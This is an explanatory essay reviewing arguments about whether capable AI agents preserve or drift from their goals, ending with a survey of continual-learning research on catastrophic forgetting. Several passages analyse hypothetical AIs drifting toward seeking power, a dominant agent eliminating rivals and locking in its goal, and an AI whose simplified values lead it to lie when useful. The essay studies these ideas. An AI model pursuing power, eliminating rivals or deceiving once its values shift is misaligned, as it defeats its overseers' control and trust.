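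The argument starts from the claim that a capable agent's goal is part of what it has learned, so further learning can change it. To keep wanting paperclips, the agent must translate the concept each time its world model changes, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that it only wants them because of an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable. Meanwhile, it has to compete with agents that want intelligence or power for its own sake and act directly on their latest understanding of the world. The author expects those agents to win if the competition is harsh enough. The essay follows the philosopher Nick Land in predicting that goals will tend toward increasing intelligence itself, which may be no better for humans than paperclips.

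The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser would also do science and acquire computing power, because both help it make paperclips. The author agrees, but thinks competition tests whether an agent's whole system of motives survives reflection and unexpected changes, not just whether the agent picks useful subgoals.

Of the burdens the essay describes, translating the concept is most clearly a cost of preserving a goal. Learning that a goal came from an accident needn't burden the agent, since the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues keep their goals whatever the origin. Refusing modifications could be a greater burden if some of them would have made the agent more effective, but such an agent can still accept harmless improvements.

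Rival agents that want intelligence or power also have to translate their goals, because a better world model might revise those concepts too. Ngo expects both concepts to remain fairly simple even for a superintelligence, because it would still think about the world at many scales, but he suggests that "human flourishing" might be almost as simple. If so, the advantage of wanting power over wanting something more specific may be small.

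### How much a small cost matters

The size of this advantage determines how long competition would take to remove the other agents. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. One grows by 10% a year, and the other loses a fixed share of its growth to maintaining its goal. If the second agent loses 5% of its growth, it will be half the size of the first after about 150 years. If it loses 1%, this takes about 760 years, and if it loses 0.00003%, the storage share calculated above, it takes about 25 million years. Faster growth shortens these times. If the first agent doubles every month, a 5% loss halves the second agent's relative size in a little over two years, but a 0.00003% loss still takes almost 400,000 years to do so.

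Chance can also outweigh a small disadvantage. Natural selection has little effect on a disadvantage much smaller than one divided by the size of the breeding population. If something similar is true of AI agents, millions of them would have to compete before a disadvantage of one part in 3.6 million made much difference. The competitive argument therefore works only if translation uses far more resources than storage, and the essay doesn't include an estimate of how much translation uses.

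Competition may also favour something other than intelligence. One commenter on the essay pointed out that ants are very successful because they suit their particular environments. If small AI agents could copy themselves using almost no resources and steal useful mechanisms from one another, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

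The author thinks the strongest objection is instead that an agent with a narrow goal might win once, eliminate its rivals and prevent new ones from appearing. The author answers that it would still have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants, all of which take intelligence. That is true, but these tasks don't restore competition, so the agent could still get by with an inefficient translation, like the unrivalled institution in *AGI and Lock-in*. The inefficiency could still threaten its goal if its descendants competed with one another, which is presumably one reason it would police them.

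Some goals are also more harmful to an agent when rivals can exploit them. Omohundro's example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep travelling in a circle, and if each trip costs 100 dollars, it will lose 300 dollars per circuit. Another agent could profit by selling it the tickets. To stop losing money, the agent has to give up at least one of the three preferences, and any of them would do. But Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't expect to be exploited has little to lose from keeping its inconsistencies, and saves the effort of removing them. The threat of exploitation also pushes agents towards more consistent values, but not necessarily simpler ones.

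The author of the essay lists five findings that would count against the argument:

- Increasingly capable models preserve their exact training targets through major changes of ontology.
- Agents that can modify themselves protect arbitrary goals without drifting toward a general desire for more options.
- Agents that aim for intelligence routinely lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
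- Reflection doesn't usually destabilise narrow goals in humans or AIs.
- A single dominant agent locks in a narrow goal before competition can have any effect.

Researchers could test the first three in simulated environments, although a commenter who found the argument plausible had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on. The opposite results wouldn't settle whether computational cost was the cause. If a model's goal changed as it became more capable, keeping the goal might have taken too much computation, but training might also have overwritten it for unrelated reasons.

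The essay's evidence from humans has the same problem. Evolution gave people drives for food, sex and status, and people now build particle accelerators and spend their lives on chess. The author concludes that goals become broader as intelligence increases. But people still have the original drives, and nothing in these examples suggests that they took up physics because the desire for food had come to require too much computation.

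### Goals that become unnatural

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (September 2024), Jessica Taylor argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents want the same thing. Her argument does not rely on competition. She offers it as an alternative to two more extreme views: strong orthogonality and what she calls diagonality, the view that agents' final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that are unaffected by it.

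One of her arguments is that intelligence and goals will be correlated, because goals are stated in terms of an ontology and more intelligent agents tend to have different ontologies. For example, paperclips are natural to care about at around human intelligence, but become less so as an agent moves away from human concepts.

An agent could try to translate the old goal into its new ontology, but Taylor thinks the translation would usually involve distortions she calls warps. Historical changes in physics haven't just added detail to the old ontology while agreeing with the rest, so some of the old structure has to change. You could choose a measure of the distortion and look for the translation that minimizes it, as de Blanc does with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Taylor objects that the choice of measure looks more like a preference than something an agent could get right or wrong. If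 she is right, more computation wouldn't remove the problem.

Taylor says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found a satisfactory method of translation, but after looking at the problem for a while, she doubts one exists. A commenter replied that this is very weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable, which seems fair. A faithful translation also needs to preserve only the parts of the old ontology that the goal refers to, as de Blanc's map did for the right end of the corridor.

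Her other efficiency argument concerns the length of an agent's description. Values that reuse concepts and mechanisms the agent already needs take less code to specify than values that need their own. The difference matters very little for storage, since 20 extra bits are negligible in a model with a trillion parameters, but it could matter much more for which agents come to exist. If the probability that some process finds an agent halves with every extra bit of description, an agent whose goal takes 20 more bits is about a million times less likely to appear. The argument depends on that assumption, however, and it is about how agents arise, not whether an existing agent would drop its goal.

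Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, where 0 would mean complete convergence and 90 would mean independence. She adds that it isn't clear what question she is answering with this number. One commenter guessed 60 degrees.

Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, had earlier argued that a fixed goal could leave an agent unable to do science. Gillis thinks most people get through major changes in their worldview because they don't have a single rigid utility function. Different parts of a person's mind, active at different times and in different moods, react differently to a new idea. Some reactions work better than others, and the person gradually combines them, changing their values in the process. An agent that couldn't do this couldn't make the conceptual changes that pioneering science requires. Gillis concludes that a paperclip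 maximiser that kept its goal would stall before it became very dangerous, and that one capable of rapid self-improvement would first drift toward a different goal.

This would be a much larger cost than any considered so far, but the evidence for it comes only from humans, who may need flexible values to survive a change of ontology because of how their brains work. An artificial agent could perhaps consider several translations of its goal at once, give each a probability, and keep pursuing the same goal while uncertain what it meant.

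In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was trained on a fixed objective, predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them. Its success also contradicted Gillis's expectation that an AI able to solve protein folding, one of his examples of pioneering science, would have to be open to changes in what it wanted. But AlphaFold worked with existing concepts such as amino acids and the positions of atoms, so the result provides little evidence about discoveries that require an agent to replace its concepts.

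## The view that old goals become undefined and are repaired by simplifying them

An agent may have plenty of room to store an old goal and still be unable to use it, because nothing in its new world model matches what the goal refers to. The agent then has to decide what the goal now means, and some researchers expect it to prefer a simple answer. They therefore expect goals to change for a reason that has little to do with saving resources.

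### Souls and heaven

Tegmark, a physicist, argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an AI's efforts to understand the world conflict with its efforts to keep its goal. He accepts Omohundro's reasons for expecting an AI to do both. But with a better world model, an AI may not only reach the same goal more efficiently but also find that the goal was misguided, meaningless or undefined.

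Tegmark imagines an AI programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark asks what the AI would do next. He thinks the same thing could happen to any goal we state in our present concepts, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life.

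The AI might keep pursuing its old goal. An agent that learns from evidence rarely gives a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. If it thinks there is a one in a billion chance that souls exist, and a campaign for church attendance would save 1,000 of them if they do, the campaign has an expected gain of a millionth of a soul. Every plan scores zero if souls don't exist, so the campaign still has a higher expected score than doing nothing. The AI has kept its goal, but it now chooses its actions entirely for their effects in a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. If it also cared about something else, such as human health, the goal about souls would have a billionth of its former influence and would in practice stop affecting what the AI did.

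Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, describes a medieval believer in the same position, whose highest goal is to get to heaven. To keep that goal unchanged after losing their faith, the believer would have to recreate much of their old ontology and act on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists. Ngo thinks the sensible response is to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. A large AI could probably store the old ontology, but Ngo objects that the goal would no longer fit into the organised structure of the agent's other beliefs.

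Tegmark also notes that people often change their goals as they grow up and learn more, and suggests that this tendency may even increase with intelligence. In *Friendly AI*, a later version of the argument, Tegmark (2017) asks how many adults are still motivated by watching *Teletubbies*. But growing up changes much more than a person's world model, so this is weak evidence that better understanding causes the change in goals.

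He also argues that an AI might come to understand its own goal and reject it, as people reject the "goal" of their genes. Our ancestors evolved a desire for sex because it led to offspring, but people can now satisfy that desire while using contraceptives. In his 2017 version of the argument, Tegmark imagines ants building a robot that shares their goals. The robot might lose interest in anthills once it was as intelligent as a human.

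The comparison with genes works less well than the example of souls. As Tegmark explains, people are loyal to their emotional preferences and never held the genetic goal, so learning more did not cause people who use contraceptives to give up a goal. The comparison is a better warning about an AI whose training gave it only rough stand-ins for the intended goal.

According to Tegmark, the only goals we can currently program that are sure to stay well defined are those expressed purely in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, and we have no reason to think that any of them would be good for humanity. Even these goals may become undefined if the physics behind them is later revised. In de Blanc's example, quantum physics left the temperature goal undefined.

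### Simplicity against conservatism

Tegmark doesn't predict what would replace an undefined goal, but Ngo does in *Value systematization*. He uses the term to mean that an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader values. He compares this to the history of science, in which physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as the result of traits that increased reproductive success.

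Ngo thinks an agent revising its values weighs simplicity against conservatism, his term for how much of its existing values it would preserve. This is similar to how a scientist weighs a theory's simplicity against its fit to the data. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Utilitarianism accounts for many of the original intuitions and covers cases they didn't, but it also contradicts some of them, so it appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism. Someone who turns separate worries about damage to nature into a commitment to environmentalism gives up much less of what they originally valued.

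"Simpler" is hard to define here. A commenter objected that nobody would call general relativity simpler than Newton's theory. Ngo answered that it is simpler than Newton's theory with an ad hoc correction for the orbit of Mercury, and said he was considering whether agents really seek "well-foundedness", the ability to derive everything from a few premises. He also measures the simplicity of a value relative to the concepts an agent already uses. "Doing what God wants" is a short goal for a believer, but an atheist would need a longer description that specifies which god and what that god would want.

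Ngo applies the idea to an AI that has learned several values in training. Curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources might become special cases of wanting power over the world. Obedience and human morality might become special cases of doing what humans would have wanted under ideal conditions. Simplification could therefore make an AI safer or more dangerous, and Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict or detect.

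He suggests three sources of conservatism in neural networks. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes many small changes to a network's parameters, so the network's representations of its values will usually change slowly. The training signal can also weaken as it passes back from output to input, which may protect values that the network represents in its early layers. And developers may limit large changes, for example by making each training step smaller, because a network whose core parts kept shifting would be unreliable.

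The first of these is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a small change in the parameters could leave most of an AI's goals in place but alter which ones it pursues for their own sake. Ngo gives the example of a person who values honesty for itself, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only as a means to welfare, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. Developers will probably add more such techniques because they help a network generalise to new tasks. An AI might also learn to prefer simple reasoning. If its developers rewarded it for accurately describing its intentions before each task, it might come to favour intentions that it could explain and justify quickly, and further training could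 then build those into its values.

### Why speed is not the main trade-off

Ngo used to think that agents had to balance simplicity against speed, because a broad principle takes longer to apply than a specific rule. He changed his mind partly because agents can remember what the principle recommends, as utilitarians do with their everyday rules.

His other reason is that complicated values can also be slow. People who follow separate moral rules may have no procedure for resolving conflicts between them, and religious scholars argue at length about how each rule in the Bible or the Torah applies to modern life. Suppose, to use invented figures, that working out a policy from a broad principle takes 10,000 steps and the policy then serves for 1,000 decisions, an average of ten steps per decision. If looking up a rule takes one step, but one decision in a hundred raises a conflict that takes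 2,000 steps to settle, using the rules takes an average of 21 steps per decision, about twice as many.

The scholars' debates also show that preserving a legacy goal can require continued interpretation. The text of the Torah hasn't grown, but its readers have more to interpret because each new technology raises cases that the original rules didn't settle. A larger library wouldn't reduce this work.

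### Alice, Bob and the economy

Ruthenis had once held a similar view, but by the time he replied to Ngo he had found a simpler explanation. He asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would rewrite itself to value W, even if W were a simple principle that generated all three. It might use W as a shortcut when it had to plan quickly, but it would keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z. To replace them, it would need a desire for systematic values strong enough to overpower them. He also thought the biases of gradient descent couldn't explain why people seem to systematize their values when they do moral philosophy, since people don't learn the way neural networks do. This is a good objection to using utilitarians as evidence about training, but it leaves open whether training simplifies a network's values.

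Ruthenis's alternative is that an agent translates its values between levels of description. An agent can model the world as people, as social groups or as countries, with far fewer variables at each step up. To find the value of a high-level state, it averages the values of the low-level states that might lie behind it:

u′(high) = the expected value of u(low), given high

Suppose an agent cares only about Alice and Bob, and counts one point for each of them who has a job. If each has a 95% chance of a job in a strong economy and an 85% chance in a weak one, the agent expects 1.9 points in a strong economy and 1.7 in a weak one. When planning national policy, the agent can store these two numbers and stop thinking about Alice and Bob most of the time, so to an observer it would seem to care about people in general.

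De Blanc's method uses the same kind of average, but it translates between two different models of a corridor. Ruthenis's agent has one model that doesn't change, and it would need to translate its values even if that model were perfect. Because the higher levels have fewer variables, different values often end up attached to the same variable, so "I like Alice and Bob" turns into "I like people". At the highest level there might be only one value left, such as human flourishing. Ruthenis explains movement from broad values to specific ones as the same translation going down the levels.

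None of this changes what the agent ultimately wants. If a trade deal would strengthen the economy but close the factory where Alice and Bob both work, leaving each with a 20% chance of a job, the deal wins by 1.9 to 1.7 on the stored numbers. It scores only 0.4 when checked against the original values, so an ideal agent would reject it. A human, however, might have thought about the economy for so long that they now value it for itself. Ruthenis thinks this happens because people never stop learning their values, and that it explains how someone can drift from following separate moral rules to utilitarianism.

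Ngo agreed that an agent with a perfect world model would keep caring about Alice and Bob, but objected that real agents don't have one, and that finding a higher-level concept can change the lower-level ones. For example, before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, which they mixed up with their religious beliefs. Darwin's theory gave them a different concept of fitness and showed that the old one had never been fully specified. Ngo thinks values are often underspecified in the same way. An agent can keep its old values and accept that they leave many questions open, such as what counts as lying, or it can adopt a broader principle that answers those questions and let the old values change.

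### The gear and the piston

Ruthenis proposed a machine as an example, to avoid the complications of human relationships. An agent wants a particular gear to turn once a minute and has an accurate model of how that gear moves. It then learns what the gear does in the machine as a whole. Ruthenis saw no reason why learning this would change what the agent wants.

Ngo gave three ways this could happen. As the gear wears down, the agent may have to decide what counts as the same gear. If it learns about relativity, it will find that "turning" and "a minute" depend on the observer's frame of reference. Or it may realise that it had always meant "the gear that drives the piston", and that a different gear does this.

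Ruthenis classed the first two as ontological crises, which he considered a separate subject. He thought the third was an ordinary mistake. If you are about to send money to a friend and notice that you have a stranger's account number, you correct the number, but you still want to pay your friend.

Ngo then changed the example so that the agent makes no mistake. It wants this particular gear to turn, and this gear does drive the piston. But the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms, so no clear line separates it from some other gear. The agent switches to valuing "the gear that drives the piston", because that has a clear and simple definition. It would now be content if someone swapped the gear for a copy. Ruthenis replied that the agent may only have discovered what it valued from the start. This can happen when an agent has no direct access to its own values and has to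 guess at them, as humans often do.

An observer couldn't easily tell which description was right, since the agent would behave the same way under both after the switch. But if the designers had wanted this gear and no other, perhaps because it was an antique, the simpler definition would lose their goal, even though the agent regarded the change as a clarification.

By the end, Ruthenis and Ngo disagreed mainly about how often the logic applies. Ruthenis claimed that an agent will keep a value if its model of the valued thing is accurate at the relevant level and the value doesn't conflict with any others. Ngo thought an isolated gear was too artificial an example, because nearly all the values of humans and AIs concern much more complex things, which leaves more room for a better model to change them. If he is right, Ruthenis's conditions will seldom hold for long.

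### Settling conflicts without simplifying

Even a value that leaves questions open may not need a simpler replacement. Wei Dai, another commenter on *Value systematization*, asked why a conflict between two values calls for repair at all. An agent could go with whichever feels stronger at the time, as people often do without thinking about it. Ruthenis made a similar point about people who follow moral rules. They may hesitate, but they eventually act, so he models them as adding up each option's scores under their different rules.

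Ngo replied to Ruthenis that adding up scores only moves the problem to the weights, because the result depends on exactly how much weight each rule has. Suppose a lie scores −3 for dishonesty and 2.9 for kindness. The agent tells the truth, but it would lie if kindness had 5% more weight, and its earlier behaviour may not show which weight is correct.

But an agent can also fill such gaps by adding detail to its values instead of simplifying them. A commenter in *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct* suggested that someone could settle a conflict between two rules by noting which one takes priority in that situation. Skills often develop this way. The commenter quotes the chess player Josh Waitzkin, who describes learning fixed values for the pieces and then learning so many exceptions that he no longer relied on the fixed values. Another commenter replied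 that chess players have a single aim, winning, by which they can judge which exceptions are right. Moral rules may have no such aim.

Exceptions needn't take up much space either. Twenty rules form 190 pairs that could conflict, but ranking the rules by importance settles every conflict, and an agent can store that ranking in about 61 bits. A strict ranking would be crude, because a trivial breach of one rule would outweigh a disaster under the next. But it would be enough for an agent that only needed a definite answer in every case, and the agent could keep all its rules.

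The human evidence also suggests that people differ in how much they want a unifying principle. The same commenter quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. Students at the University of Pennsylvania readily explained their judgements, mostly in terms of whether anyone had been hurt. Of the twelve groups he studied, they were the only one in which a majority (73%) tolerated the act in one especially disgusting story. Working-class adults a few blocks away were often puzzled that he wanted a reason. If undefined cases were enough to make people simplify their values, the two groups should have differed less. Education and social expectations seem to matter a lot.

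Dai's own suggestions fit this. People may simplify their values so that they can reason about them explicitly, show others that they hold approved values, or gain status as moral philosophers. Or they may carry over a taste for simplicity from science, where it works well. He wasn't sure how any of this applied to AI. The need to reason explicitly seems the most likely to apply to AI, particularly if developers train AIs to explain their intentions.

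### Ngo's doubts

Ngo calls his account speculative and raises several problems with it. One is that simpler values may not make the whole agent simpler. "Maximise welfare" is a short instruction, but an agent that follows it may need a more complicated set of strategies than one that follows a list of everyday rules. If training favours simple networks overall, it might favour the longer list of values. Ngo thinks resolving this will take a better definition of simplicity.

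Another is that values can also become narrower, which he calls value concretization. People who start out wanting to do good in general may come to care mainly about one cause, and people who value friendship may come to care mainly about particular friends. The two processes can work together. For example, an agent might have ten values that each take 100 bits to describe. If it merges nine of them into one principle of 150 bits, the remaining value grows from 10% of the total to 40%, so dropping it becomes a much more effective way to simplify the whole set. An account that allows values to become either broader or narrower makes few definite predictions about which values an agent will end up with.

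Ngo also expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because he thinks the human brain is much more limited in space and data than an artificial network and so needs to simplify more. He is probably right about data. The claim about space is less certain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, while a large language model has about a trillion parameters, although engineers can keep enlarging a network.

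### What more hardware would change

If agents simplified their values only to save resources, larger agents would do it less. Suppose an agent with a trillion parameters could replace a million-bit list of values with a thousand-bit principle, but would then achieve 1% less of what it originally wanted. At the capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter found by Morris and colleagues, the space saved is worth only about a 36,000th of that loss. The agent would make the change only if it, or the process that trained it, favoured simplicity for some other reason. Ruthenis doubts that many agents favour simplicity so strongly. He points out that the simplest values are no values, so any agent that still wants something must be limiting its preference for simplicity.

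A much weaker preference for simplicity could be enough to decide cases where the old values give no answer. Conservatism can't guide the agent there, because every way of extending the goal agrees equally well with the choices it has already settled, and extra memory wouldn't supply the missing answer. The agent would keep its old choices and extend them in a simple way, which is a much milder change than replacing its values with a single principle. It could still be a serious change if most of the situations the agent later faced were new.

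More resources could even help old goals survive. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treats an agent's goals as parties that bargain with one another and with a further goal of making them all more systematic. A goal that gained influence early might keep some of it after the rest of the agent became far more intelligent. Ngo says that he can usually fulfil his past selves' wishes with very few of his resources, because he now has more than they did, and he hopes that AIs will treat humans the same way. This would work for a past self who wanted to visit the sea, but no amount of resources would fulfil the medieval believer's wish to reach heaven.

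## What it costs a neural network to keep an old skill while it learns

Research on continual learning has measured a closely related cost. In continual learning, a system learns a sequence of tasks or facts without retraining from scratch, and it tends to forget earlier ones as it learns new ones. The experiments test skills and facts, not goals, but a network that stored a goal in the same way would have to protect it from the same forgetting.

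A neural network uses many of its weights for several tasks. Gradient descent changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the loss, a measure of error, on the current data. If those data cover only a new task, a change that helps with it can ruin the network's performance on an old one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that it doesn't happen when training mixes data from all the tasks, because gradient descent then fits the weights to all of them at once.

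### One weight and two tasks

Suppose a network has a single weight, w. The old task wants it to be 0 and has a loss of w². The new task wants it to be 1 and has a loss of (w − 1)². To learn the new task while protecting the old one, we can minimise

(w − 1)² + λw²

where λ sets how much the old task counts. The minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ).

| | Weight | Loss on the old task | Loss on the new task |
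|---|---|---|---|
| No protection (λ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| λ = 3 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| A separate weight for each task | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising λ only moves the loss from one task to the other. Adding a second weight removes the loss, so the compromise came from having too few weights, and avoiding it requires storing one more number.

This works only if the input shows which task is under way, so that the network can apply the right weight. If the two tasks require different answers to the same input, they conflict, and extra weights won't help. A network can also forget when it has plenty of weights and the tasks don't conflict, because training changed a weight that the old task relied on. Better training could prevent that loss without a tradeoff.

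### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, applies a penalty like λw² to every weight, but makes it stronger for the weights that matter most to the old task. After the network has learned task A, it learns task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is the value it had at the end of task A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, taken from a quantity called the Fisher information. It approximates how steeply the loss on task A curves upwards as the weight moves away from its old value. If one weight has an importance of 100 and another has an importance of 1, moving the first by 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as moving the second by 1.

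Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a new fixed order. Ordinary training lost the earlier tasks. A penalty that treated all weights alike preserved the first task much better but left too little capacity to learn the second properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence and its error rate rose only modestly. When two tasks were very different, the network used different weights for them in its early layers, so it partly used the solution in the last row of the table.

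They also trained agents on ten Atari games in turn, giving up to one point per game, with a full point for human-level play. Agents with EWC learned to play several games, while those without it never learned more than one, so their total stayed below one point. The agents with EWC also had a separate short-term memory of recent play and a few separate weights for each game, so EWC wasn't their only protection against forgetting.

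EWC stores two extra numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per number, that adds 4 terabytes to the model's own 2. Only training uses these numbers, so the finished model runs no slower. The storage doesn't have to grow with the number of tasks, because two quadratic penalties can be combined into one. If task A pulls a weight towards 0 with an importance of 3, and task B pulls it towards 1 with an importance of 1, the two together pull it towards 0.25 with an importance of 4.

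Each task a network learns leaves its weights less free to change. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

### Rehearsing old material

Developers can also mix old data into the new data, a method called replay. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this impractical when there are many tasks, because the stored data would grow in proportion to their number. For language models, however, very little old data seems to be enough.

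Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much models forget in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, a model's first and broadest stage of training. The runs covered five model sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and twelve kinds of new text. When pretraining text made up 1% of the training mix, the models forgot little and learned the new text about as well as they did without it. One run used about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text for this, while pretraining itself had used 5.1 billion tokens even for the smallest model.

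Bethune and colleagues fitted a formula to the rise in loss on the old data:

rise in loss = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

D is the amount of new text, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of old data in the mix. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. For mathematics problems, which look very different from the pretraining text, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74, so raising p from 0 to 1% divides the first term by about 28. For Wikipedia, which is closer to the pretraining text, the same increase divides the term by only about 2. Larger models also forget less. Going from the smallest model to the largest divides the first term for mathematics by about 13.

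The remaining term, E, is about 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. It isn't really forgetting, because fine-tuning took larger steps than the last stage of pretraining, which would have undone some of the model's final refinement even with only old data.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) objects that replay becomes less efficient as a model gains experience, because there is more to replay. If each earlier stage needed 1% of training, a model with fifty earlier stages would use half of its training for replay. A mixed sample from all the stages might need less, but Bethune and colleagues tested only one earlier stage.

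The developers may not have to store the old data, since a language model can generate text that resembles it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled text from the copy, and then penalised the model for changing its predictions on that text. A model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. It kept all its earlier skills when trained this way, but its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without the generated text. When they used the method to teach a version of Llama with about a billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the model lost almost none of its accuracy on tests of science and general knowledge.

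This kind of replay requires a second copy of the model during training, as well as computation to generate the text. In most of these experiments, each step paired a batch of new text with a batch of replay text, so a step would take at least twice as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning. But replay can also save computation. Developers who don't use it can reduce forgetting by taking smaller steps, but if the steps are a tenth of the size, the model needs about ten times as many to learn the same amount. Marek and colleagues found that with replay they could take large steps without much forgetting, so training finished sooner.

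Replay failed to prevent forgetting when a model had little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two small models that had learned mostly from English. The one trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one trained on 17,000 could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Changing the strength of the penalty only shifted the balance between the two languages, as λ does in the example with one weight. Developers do train small models this heavily in practice because they are cheaper to run than large ones, and some have used up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

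### Giving new knowledge its own weights

A network can avoid sharing weights between tasks by adding new ones for each task and freezing the old ones, but then it grows with every task. As a compromise, Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of a language model with a pool of a million memory slots and changed only a few at a time. They chose which slots to change with a scoring rule from document search. It multiplies how heavily the current batch uses a slot by the logarithm of how rare that slot is in 1,000 batches of general text. A slot that every general batch uses scores zero and stays fixed. For a slot that only nine general batches use, the logarithm is about 4.6.

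They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and measured how far its score fell on a separate set of questions:

| Method | Fall in score on the separate questions |
|---|---|
| Changing all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA (training small added matrices and freezing the rest) | 71% |
| Changing 500 memory slots per step | 11% |

The model learned the new facts at least as well with the memory slots as with the other methods. The main drawback was the extra storage. The pool held about a billion numbers and replaced a layer with 50 million, which made a 1.3-billion-parameter model roughly three-quarters larger. Computation doesn't have to grow to match, because each token uses only a tiny part of the pool.

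The larger size may explain some of the advantage, but not all of it, because the same model forgot much more when Lin and colleagues changed every slot that a batch used. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, a 2026 follow-up, adds such slots to pretrained models. It reports minimal forgetting with this method and severe damage to mathematical reasoning when all the weights change.

Some forgetting can be prevented with less computation. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models during training to find out where forgetting occurs. It was concentrated in the output embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to score each possible next token, for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. New learning took place elsewhere. In the seven setups where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, a one-line change to the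 optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting without making the models worse at the new material.

That share of the forgetting therefore didn't come from conflict or a shortage of weights. The models lost what the new text left out, and as far as we can tell, the complexity of the old material made no difference. If goals behaved the same way, an agent would be more likely to lose the ones its recent training hadn't exercised, whether simple or complex. Han and colleagues could undo less than 5% of the damage by editing the affected embeddings afterwards, so developers have to apply the remedy during training.

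### Staying close to the original model

How much a network forgets also depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate supplied answers, while in reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and learns from a reward for the good ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. Performance on older tests hardly changed when the models learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell substantially when they made the same improvement through supervised fine-tuning.

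They explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's behaviour. Suppose a network has to show that a handwritten digit is even by naming any even digit. At first it gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1 and "9" a probability of 0.4. The smallest change that makes it always right is to rule out "9" and scale up the others in proportion, to 0.83 and 0.17. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of extra surprise that de Blanc used, this moves its behaviour 0.74 bits from the old. If a teacher instead trains it to answer "8" for every even digit, its behaviour moves 3.3 bits, although it is no more accurate. Reinforcement learning tends to find the smaller change because it starts from answers the network already gives.

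In a small network trained on this task, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models, the figure was 71%. Changes in the weights were poorer predictors, accounting for 34% to 58%, even when Shenfeld and colleagues scaled them by importance as EWC does. They also calculated which labels would change the small network's behaviour least and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the advantage doesn't depend on rewards.

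Reinforcement learning takes compute because the model has to generate many answers, and it can't learn from a good answer it never produces. This could be a problem when an agent has to acquire an entirely new concept, because the right answers may be very unlikely under its old model. Even the smallest change that teaches the concept could then be large. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test changes of that kind, and they don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

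### How memory grows with the number of tasks

These remedies have limits in theory as well. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, studied a learner that meets k tasks in order. Each task is a source of labelled examples, and the learner can draw as many as it likes before moving on, but it can't go back. At the end, it has to label examples from every task with an error of at most ε. Chen and colleagues proved that the memory this takes can be proportional to

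k × d × b / ε

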